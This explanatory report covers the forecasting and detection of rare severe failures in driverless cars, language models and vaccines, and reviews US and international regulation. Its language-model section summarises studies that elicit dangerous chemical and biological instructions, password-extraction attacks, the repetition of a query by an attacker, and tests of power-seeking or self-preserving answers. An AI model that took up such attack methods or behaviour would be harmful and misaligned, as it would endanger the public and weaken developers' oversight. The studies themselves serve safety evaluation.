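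Predictions could easily fall within the intervals, since three crashes in three years are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 a year. The published formula also multiplies the chance of a crash by the number of hours in a year but not by the number of near misses. An intersection with twice as many equally severe near misses would get the same prediction, so the agreement with real crashes is hard to interpret.

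Counting crashes in the simulation directly gave far worse predictions. This method predicted 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that really had fewer than three, and none at some other intersections. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute this to the training data, which contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the program had little from which to learn how people fail to avoid a crash.

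Other studies give similar reasons for caution. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme value model to near misses recorded by Waymo's sensors and tested it on held-out near misses. The model predicted too many of the most severe ones, which are the ones that matter for extrapolation, and too few of the milder ones. Betschinske and colleagues found that estimates of collision rates depend heavily on which measure of danger the analyst chooses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking risks but not for estimating their absolute size. That seems right. A city can use them to decide which intersection to rebuild first, but a regulator needs an absolute rate to judge whether a fleet is safer than human drivers.

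All these predictions are for crashes of any severity, so predicting deaths requires a further step. Time to collision does not measure how hard the impact would be. Two cars moving slowly in a queue can come within half a second of colliding, even though the worst outcome would be a dented bumper.

### Forecasting the worst query to a language model

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, may similarly test a model on a few thousand queries before release, after which users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the AI company Anthropic, uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst of many queries from a much smaller sample.

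A language model can give different answers to the same query. It might refuse a dangerous request 99,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. Like time to collision, *p* shows how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if the failure never occurs in the test.

They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. They then fit a straight line:

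**ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b**

Extending the line to a share of 1 in *n* gives a forecast for the worst of *n* queries. Under this forecast, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, which is three quarters in this invented example.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that it produces the behavior |
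|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A developer also needs the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behavior:

**aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when every query looks safe. If a billion queries each independently have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

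Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. For most tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and checking many answers.

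The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 250-fold for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Given the 50-fold average, the 28 percent of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by about 3,000-fold or more on average. Many of these misses would matter little in practice because the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 percent of the time.

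In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, again with small errors.

The largest extrapolation in the worst-query tests was 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment would be a million-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has tested whether it does.

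### Follow-ups with real users' queries

According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the sample and that the sample includes the kinds of query that turn out to be worst. The second assumption is easier to satisfy in Jones and colleagues' tests than it would be with queries from the public, because their queries for each substance all came from the same instruction to the same model.

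Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 real chatbot queries marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With samples of 44 queries, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently more accurate for larger models.

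A sample of 44 is very small, but a larger one may not solve the problem. In a related test on one of the models, forecasts for ten times as many queries were too low on average when based on 1,000 queries, slightly too high when based on 5,000, and much too high when based on 25,000.

To remedy this, they train the model until its worst failures lie close to the forecast line. In an artificial task where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempts with real queries left the models unable to give usable replies. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and cut the squared error about threefold.

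*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for harmful requests, but in an easier test. It used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst of the other 70 percent, a set only 2.3 times as large. The queries consisted of 25 versions of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

### Estimating the chance of one rare output

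Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a model will produce a particular output when its inputs come from a known distribution. Ordinary testing almost never produces a very rare output, so the tester cannot tell a chance of one in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion. They studied the simplest case, in which the output is a single token (a word or part of one) and the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

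One study compared importance sampling, guided by a search for inputs that trigger the output of interest, with extrapolation from the model's internal states. The extrapolation method splits the state for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real inputs give a million artificial states.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. The search often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and tends to overestimate. Their alternative moves toward the rare output in stages, as Norden and colleagues did with near collisions. On models with one to four layers and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, it was usually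 more accurate when errors in either direction counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Commercial models are vastly larger, so these results show only what the methods can do in principle.

### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation from a sample cannot account for a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password task, 0.32 percent of the queries were optimized attacks. A sample of 44 queries had about an 87 percent chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 queries almost always contained at least one. A more flexible tail formula would not have helped, because the other queries carried little information about the attacks.

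The people who use a system can also change. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that estimates of such probabilities require an explicit distribution of inputs and apply only to that distribution. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled only the mildest type of password request and forecast the effect of the others, the squared error rose more than fourfold. They also prove that two groups of users can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries. Two unusual queries per million can determine the worst result in a million while barely changing the average.

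Jones and colleagues assume that people who misuse a model draw their queries at random from a fixed distribution, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. An attacker who searches for failures may find a query worse than the forecast for the worst of a billion random ones. The attacker can also repeat a query. In the invented example above, the worst of 100,000 queries produced the harmful answer one time in 850. By the rule of three, someone who found that query and sent it about 2,550 times would have a 95 percent chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

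## Which public-health methods detect rare harm after a product is in use?

Extrapolation cannot predict a kind of failure that is missing from the sample, and drug trials have the same weakness. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, researchers can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000, by the rule of three. Trials can also leave out the people most at risk, such as frail patients. Health agencies therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the systematic monitoring of harms after a product enters general use. They look for safety signals, which are patterns in reports of harm that justify investigation but do not yet prove a cause.

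### The RotaShield vaccine

In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. At the time, rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year and about 600,000 children worldwide, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

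Researchers already had a faint suspicion that the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield could cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into the next. Intussusception affects one child in 2,000 to 3,000 before their first birthday, and nearly all recover with prompt treatment. In 27 trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed it, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Even if the vaccines did not cause intussusception, at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group about 39 percent of the time. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and health officials asked doctors to report any cases.

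CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. Only about 7,000 infants had received it before licensing, so we would expect about one extra case among them.

By early June 1999, doctors had reported ten cases after RotaShield, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By July 7 there were 15. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) compared the reports with the number that chance would produce in the week after a dose:

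**expected cases = doses given × normal rate per infant per year × (7 / 365)**

With 1.5 million doses and a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, this comes to about 15. Doctors had reported only 11 cases that fit the calculation, so the count alone gave no reason for alarm. But many cases go unreported, and the timing was suspicious. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill between three and seven days after a dose. (Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, so the timing didn't prove anything either.)

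Early data from a California health plan suggested that the risk was 5.7 times normal in the week after vaccination, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. None of this was conclusive, but on July 16 CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

Two larger studies settled the question, finding that infants were 37 and 30 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after their first dose as unvaccinated infants. In October the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield. More than 500,000 infants had received it (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*), which implies roughly 50 to 100 extra cases.

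Doctors can usually prevent deaths from rotavirus by rehydrating the child, which made the vaccine's risk hard to justify in the United States. The committee that advises CDC on vaccines noted that the balance of risks and benefits might differ in countries where rotavirus did more harm, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999).

### What a trial ten times larger could detect

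Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed a trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom received a placebo. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and fewer than one infant in 1,000 dropped out of the safety monitoring.

Merck expected only about eight cases of intussusception among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. The vaccine would pass only if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its relative risk was no higher than 10. (Young's criterion for driverless fleets has the same form, with a limit of 1.) With eight cases in total, no more than four could be in vaccinated infants. An independent board also watched the results throughout and could recommend stopping the trial if too many cases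 were in the vaccinated group. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94 percent chance of passing, while a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85 to 91 percent chance of crossing the board's safety limit.

RotaTeq passed Merck's trial, with a relative risk of intussusception of 1.6 and an interval of 0.4 to 6.4, according to the Sentinel Initiative, a US program that monitors medical products. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that later studies in several countries found a risk from RotaTeq and a similar vaccine, Rotarix, of about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. That would mean at most two extra cases among the 35,000 or so vaccinated infants in Merck's trial. The trial was large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, but not one a tenth as large.

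Some harms are even rarer, such as paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, which occurred once in every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses. A trial would need more than two million doses to expect three cases.

### Finding a pattern in voluntary reports

The first warning about RotaShield came from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send when they suspect a product has caused harm. A large database of these reports may cover thousands of products and kinds of harm, so analysts use a computer screening method called disproportionality analysis to find pairs of product and harm that are reported unusually often.

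Suppose a regulator has 2,000 incident reports about driverless taxis, and 300 of them concern one model.

| | Failed to yield to an emergency vehicle | Other incidents | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| All other models | 8 | 1,692 | 1,700 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the shares:

**reporting ratio = (12 / 300) / (8 / 1,700) = 8.5**

Failures to yield make up 4 percent of the reports about Model A and about 0.5 percent of the reports about other models. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for a result worth following up: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Model A exceeds all three thresholds,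 with a chi-square of about 29.

Model A could still be the safer car. If it has driven 60 million miles and the other models 20 million, it fails to yield 0.2 times per million miles, half as often as the others. Its ratio is high because it has few incidents of other kinds. If its developer halved those other incidents, the ratio would rise to 16, although the car would be no worse at yielding to ambulances.

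Ratios based on very few reports are also unstable. If chance would produce 0.05 reports, a single report gives a ratio of 20. Agencies therefore often use Bayesian methods that pull such ratios toward 1, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. The single report's ratio then falls from 20 to 2.7 (1.5/0.55), while the ratio for Model A's 12 reports, where chance would produce 3, falls only from 4.0 to 3.6.

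Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies treat these ratios as measures of risk. They see disproportionality analysis as a first screen, after which someone has to read the individual reports and judge whether the product is a likely cause. Such a review would be difficult for Tesla's crashes, because the company removes the descriptions from its public reports.

### Checking the data every week

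Analysts can monitor a suspected harm more reliably if they know how many people have used the product. The Vaccine Safety Datalink links vaccination and medical records for more than nine million members of US health plans. Since 2005, researchers have used it to check new vaccines weekly.

Frequent checks create a statistical problem. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm will give false alarms much more often if someone repeats it every week. Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the one used for vaccines. Whenever there are more events than expected, analysts calculate

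**score = (expected − observed) + observed × ln(observed / expected)**

and raise a signal if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent over the whole monitoring period.

Suppose a taxi company installs a software update and plans to monitor injury crashes until the old software would have had ten. The threshold is then 3.47. By the time the old software would have had two crashes, the new software has had seven. The score is (2 − 7) + 7 × ln(3.5), or 3.77, so the company should investigate. Six crashes would score only 2.59. Six would have been enough to raise a signal if the company had looked at the data only once, at that point, so continuous monitoring requires one more crash here.

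The standard test can raise a signal after a single event if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that waiting for at least three to six events is better, because it allows a lower threshold later. In one of their calculations, a product doubles the risk and monitoring continues until 20 events would normally have occurred. Requiring at least six events raises the chance of detecting the problem from 92 to 95 percent. It also slightly shortens the average wait for a signal, which then comes when 6.6 events would normally have occurred.

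Waymo would need about 10 million miles, or three weeks of driving, to detect a doubling of its injury crashes this way. It would need about 600 million miles, or more than three years of driving, to detect a doubling of its serious crashes.

The method has worked well for vaccines. *Active surveillance of vaccine safety* reports that an earlier version, applied to old records, detected the RotaShield problem after 2,589 doses, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. In live use, researchers found that a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. CDC then recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose.

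But it depends on having the right expected count. In early trials of the system, a new whooping cough vaccine wrongly appeared to cause more seizures than the old one. Davis attributes this mainly to health plans getting better at recording seizures. A driverless fleet could have the same problem if it began reporting crashes more thoroughly. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the tests also assume past data stay fixed, but Waymo's counts of serious crashes can change months later, when a police report arrives.

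### Working backward from the harm

A case-control study starts with people who have suffered a harm (the cases) and compares them with similar people who have not (the controls). When the harm is rare, this takes much less work than following a large population. CDC's study of the RotaShield vaccine compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, while another study of the vaccine followed records for 463,277 children.

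The same design could show whether low sun makes a driverless fleet crash. The cases would be 100 crashes, and the controls would be 400 moments of uneventful driving by the same fleet on the same streets. Suppose the sun was low in 20 of the crashes and 20 of the controls. The odds of low sun are 20 to 80 among crashes and 20 to 380 among controls, so

**odds ratio = (20 / 80) / (20 / 380) = 4.75**

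When the harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so this fleet would be nearly five times as likely to crash in low sun.

Abdel-Aty and Ding instead used crashes of human-driven vehicles as controls. They matched five of these to each of 548 crashes of Level 4 automated vehicles in California, using the same or similar locations and controlling for day and time. An odds ratio above 1 in their results means that a feature was more common in the automated vehicles' crashes.

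| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 |
| Vehicle was turning | 1.99 |
| Moderate injury | 0.63 |
| Vehicle was backing up | 0.49 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 |
| Rain | 0.34 |
| Vehicle was going straight | 0.30 |
| Vehicle was entering a traffic lane | 0.27 |
| Side of a vehicle struck head-on | 0.17 |
| Death | 0.10 |
| Vehicle ran off the road | 0.02 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers in most situations but more dangerous at dawn, at dusk and when turning. Odds ratios calculated from crashes alone compare the mix of crashes and don't measure the risk of driving, so they support neither conclusion. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have 10 crashes at dusk and 90 at other times, while automated vehicles have 5 at dusk and 9 at other times. The odds ratio for dusk is (5/9)/(10/90), or 5, even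 though the automated vehicles have half as many crashes at dusk.

The low ratios are just as hard to interpret. Few of the crashes happened in rain, but Waymo's cars did not operate in heavy rain at the time. Deaths were a small share of the automated vehicles' crashes partly because companies had to report minor crashes that human drivers seldom report. The study also controlled for time of day, so the light should usually have been similar within each matched group. That weakens the ratio for dawn and dusk, which rests on the groups where the light differed.

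A ratio of this kind can be misleading, as Waymo's later data show. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, compared with 169 of about 1,023 expected for human drivers. That gives an odds ratio of about 4.7, yet Waymo has 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than expected for human drivers. It also has 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, which makes a serious weakness in turning unlikely, at least for Waymo. The question about dawn and dusk is still open, because Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day.

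### Reducing the harm when a failure does happen

Public-health researchers also try to make failures less harmful, including failures they have not foreseen. Around 1970 William Haddon, a physician who had been the first head of the US federal road safety agency, proposed a grid for finding ways to do this, now called the Haddon matrix. Its rows are the periods before, during and after a crash. Its columns are the people, the vehicle, the physical surroundings and the social surroundings, which include companies and emergency services.

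The matrix below lists measures that might have reduced the harm when a driverless Cruise taxi hit and then dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

| | People | Car and software | Street | Company and emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | The human driver who hit her first watches for pedestrians | Slow down when a collision happens nearby | A crossing built to slow traffic | Simulate crashes that other drivers start |
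| **During** | Little that a person on foot can do | Brake harder, and have a softer front end | A lower speed limit, for a weaker impact | Limit the fleet's speed near crossings |
| **After** | Bystanders can alert the company | Stay still if someone may be under the car | Room for an ambulance | Check under the car before it moves, and train crews to lift it |

The dragging belongs in the bottom row, which a developer focused on the first impact might overlook. A rule to stay still after hitting a person would have prevented it, no matter how the person ended up under the car.

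The Safe System approach applies similar reasoning to whole road networks. It grew out of policies that Sweden and the Netherlands adopted in the 1990s, and the US Department of Transportation adopted it in 2022. Planners who follow it assume that people will make mistakes, and design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that a mistake doesn't kill anyone. Speed matters most because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour removes 56 percent of it.

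These measures reduce severity in the formula for expected harm, so they are useful when nobody knows how often a situation occurs or how likely the system is to fail in it. Halving severity in all conditions would halve expected deaths. It would also help against attackers, since a car that misses an altered stop sign does less damage at 20 miles per hour than at 40.

But lower speeds make every trip slower, and the matrix doesn't show which measures are worth their drawbacks. Gentler driving also doesn't help with harms that don't involve a collision, such as a stopped taxi blocking an ambulance.

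### Carrying drug monitoring over to AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a national system for reporting harm from AI, modeled on those for drugs, aircraft and computer security. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users and other companies could report milder harms voluntarily. The proposal starts narrowly because broad rules can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so failures of AI in medical devices would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

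Much of Gailmard and colleagues' argument concerns incentives, since a company that reports a failure may invite a lawsuit. In US aviation, NASA runs a voluntary system that protects people who report near misses from some penalties and publishes their reports without names. Gailmard and colleagues consider such protections important but expect voluntary reporting to remain incomplete even with them.

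The FDA's experience with medical AI supports that expectation. Hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The consultancy Hardian Health searched the FDA's records for AI software that isn't part of a larger machine and described its findings in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*

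The system has detected some problems. Software for planning radiation therapy had 136 reports and 45 recalls. The maker of HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, reviews its own results and reported possible missed diagnoses. But ten categories, covering 244 authorized products, had no reports or recalls. These categories include software for detecting cancer, for detecting fractures and for prioritizing the scans a radiologist reads.

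Hardian Health, which advises companies on medical regulation, concludes that users and manufacturers are failing to report errors. That is the most likely explanation, since radiologists use many of these products and no such software is always right. But the absence of reports doesn't show how many patients were harmed. A radiologist who also reads the scan may catch the software's mistake, and a manufacturer may not regard a missed tumor as a malfunction if the product is known to miss some. If nobody catches the mistake, the cancer may be found a year later, when nobody thinks to blame the software, which makes these errors much easier to overlook than a car crash.

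### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Even dramatic harms are under-reported. CDC estimated that doctors reported about half of the intussusception cases that followed RotaShield. Reports of cases that had begun before mid-August rose from 15 in early July to 112 by the end of 1999. Many of the infants had probably fallen ill before July, but their doctors reported it only after the publicity. A jump in reports after a widely publicized robotaxi crash could likewise mean more failures or only more attention.

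Calculating a rate from reports also requires a measure of exposure. Health plans know which members received a vaccine, but most driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, and a hospital may not record which scans an AI program examined.

RotaShield stayed the same product while it was on the market, so evidence from earlier doses applied to later ones. But driving software may change many times in the three years it would take to detect a doubling of Waymo's serious crashes. A developer can learn more from a short period by first installing each update in a randomly chosen half of the fleet. Both halves drive in the same weather and traffic, so those conditions can't explain a difference between them. This would help most with frequent events such as minor injuries. Serious crashes are so rare that the two halves might not differ in them for years, even if the update was dangerous.

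Drug monitoring was not designed to deal with attackers. CDC found no cases of intussusception linked to RotaShield in children vaccinated after it recommended suspending the vaccine, but an attacker who loses one way of fooling a car can look for another, so a low rate after a fix is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Publishing a detailed report may help other developers correct the same weakness, but it may also teach people how to exploit it, as the traffic-cone video did. Surveillance can detect an attack only after it has happened, so if the attack works on every car in a fleet, most of the harm may be done before anyone has counted the first reports.

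## What do regulators require, and does it catch rare severe failures?

Health agencies review a vaccine before licensing it and can withdraw it afterwards. Car regulators mostly rely on one of these two powers. The European Union, Japan and the UK use type approval, which bars a manufacturer from selling a vehicle until a government authority has approved its design. The United States and Canada use self-certification, which lets the manufacturer start selling a vehicle after declaring that it meets the safety standards. If the vehicle later proves defective, the manufacturer has to recall and fix every affected vehicle.

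US safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none tests how well software drives. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicles in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). In September 2026, Tesla began selling rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. One day later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car met federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

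| Where | Before driverless use | Afterwards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Company certifies the vehicle's equipment | Crash reports, defect investigations, recalls | In force, with no standard for driving ability |
| California | Company needs state permits | State can restrict or suspend the permits | In force, with new rules since April 2026 |
| UK | Government authorizes the vehicle | Company answers for the driving, and official inspectors investigate incidents | Act passed in 2024, with full operation planned for late 2027 |
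| EU | Type approval under a 2022 regulation | Manufacturer monitors and reports | In force, with the UN rules expected to follow |
| UN Regulation 185 | Type approval, based on a safety case | Continuous monitoring and reporting | Adopted in June 2026, with entry into force expected in January 2027 |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer overall as a result. The government announced in June 2025 that it would allow small-scale passenger pilots from spring 2026, before the full system is in place.

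The EU's 2022 regulation, as first adopted, allowed up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles meet this limit, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Authorities can't ask for that much driving before approval, so in practice they have to judge the manufacturer's reasoning.

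The UN rules for self-driving cars set no fixed performance figures, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must argue, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also let auditors examine how it manages safety. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that countries passed the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, one member's approval lets a manufacturer sell the vehicle in the others. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such recognition and lets each country decide whether to put the rules into law.

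### What US companies must report

Self-certification relies on finding faults after release, so much depends on what the regulator learns about. NHTSA's main source of information is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect that June and runs until April 2028. Companies named in the Order must report a crash if their automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

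| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist |
| The 15th of the following month | Damage probably exceeded $1,000, or was smaller but the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

The $1,000 threshold is new. If another driver bumps a robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The Order does cover crashes that a vehicle helped cause without touching anything, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the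 car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of what happened.

IIHS found fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but concluded that this reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Its researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate records. The 2025 amendment should reduce duplicates, because usually only one company now has to report each crash. But companies still don't have to report mileage, and NHTSA says on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the crash counts for miles driven.

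The reports are also hard to compare with human crash data, partly because people leave many crashes unreported. Another reason is that robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so a minor collision that costs a human driver $300 may cost an operator more than $1,000.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people misuse such data when they treat them as a comparison of safety. NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects, and for that purpose an unadjusted count can be useful. Someone who wants to claim that one system is safer than another has to establish several further things:

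- **Ability:** whether the events counted reflect the ability in question.
- **Exposure:** how many chances each system had to fail.
- **Conditions:** whether the systems drove in similar places and weather.
- **Collection:** who decided what to record and what to publish.

The last point is awkward because the company that operates a system usually has the best data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues want outsiders to be able to repeat the analysis, and propose that evaluators write down all these assumptions before drawing a conclusion. They offer no new data and have not tested the proposal, but Abdel-Aty and Ding did make a version of the mistake Lin and colleagues describe when they inferred driving risk from crashes alone.

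The Order doesn't require reports of dangerous behavior, such as running a red light, when there is no crash, but NHTSA can still investigate if it learns of the behavior another way.

### The school-bus recall

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off. A news report of this led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one incident and no crashes. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

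Austin's school district had recorded 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles as of November 20, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus. The feature had not caused this before, and the new prediction method may have looked like an improvement in tests, but the combination created the same fault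 in every car in the fleet.

Waymo's engineers noticed that violations were increasing and found the fault in October. They installed a fix between November 5 and 17. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on December 10, more than three weeks after the last car received the fix. The recall therefore did not speed up the repair, but it gave NHTSA a formal remedy whose adequacy the agency could later examine.

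The violations continued, and Austin's school district said it had issued a 20th citation by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo refused the district's request to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reports.

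One of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The November fix addressed how the software handled blocking a bus, so it could not have corrected the worker's mistake.

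Earlier evidence suggested more than one fault. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, although Austin's district alone counted 20. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Atlanta's cases began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

### Did the fix fail?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's fix had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

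A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. If there were two violations a week for ten weeks before a fix and 0.6 a week for 35 weeks after it, the totals would be 20 before and 21 after, even though the weekly rate fell by 70 percent. A fair test would also divide the violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met, which may have risen as the fleet grew.

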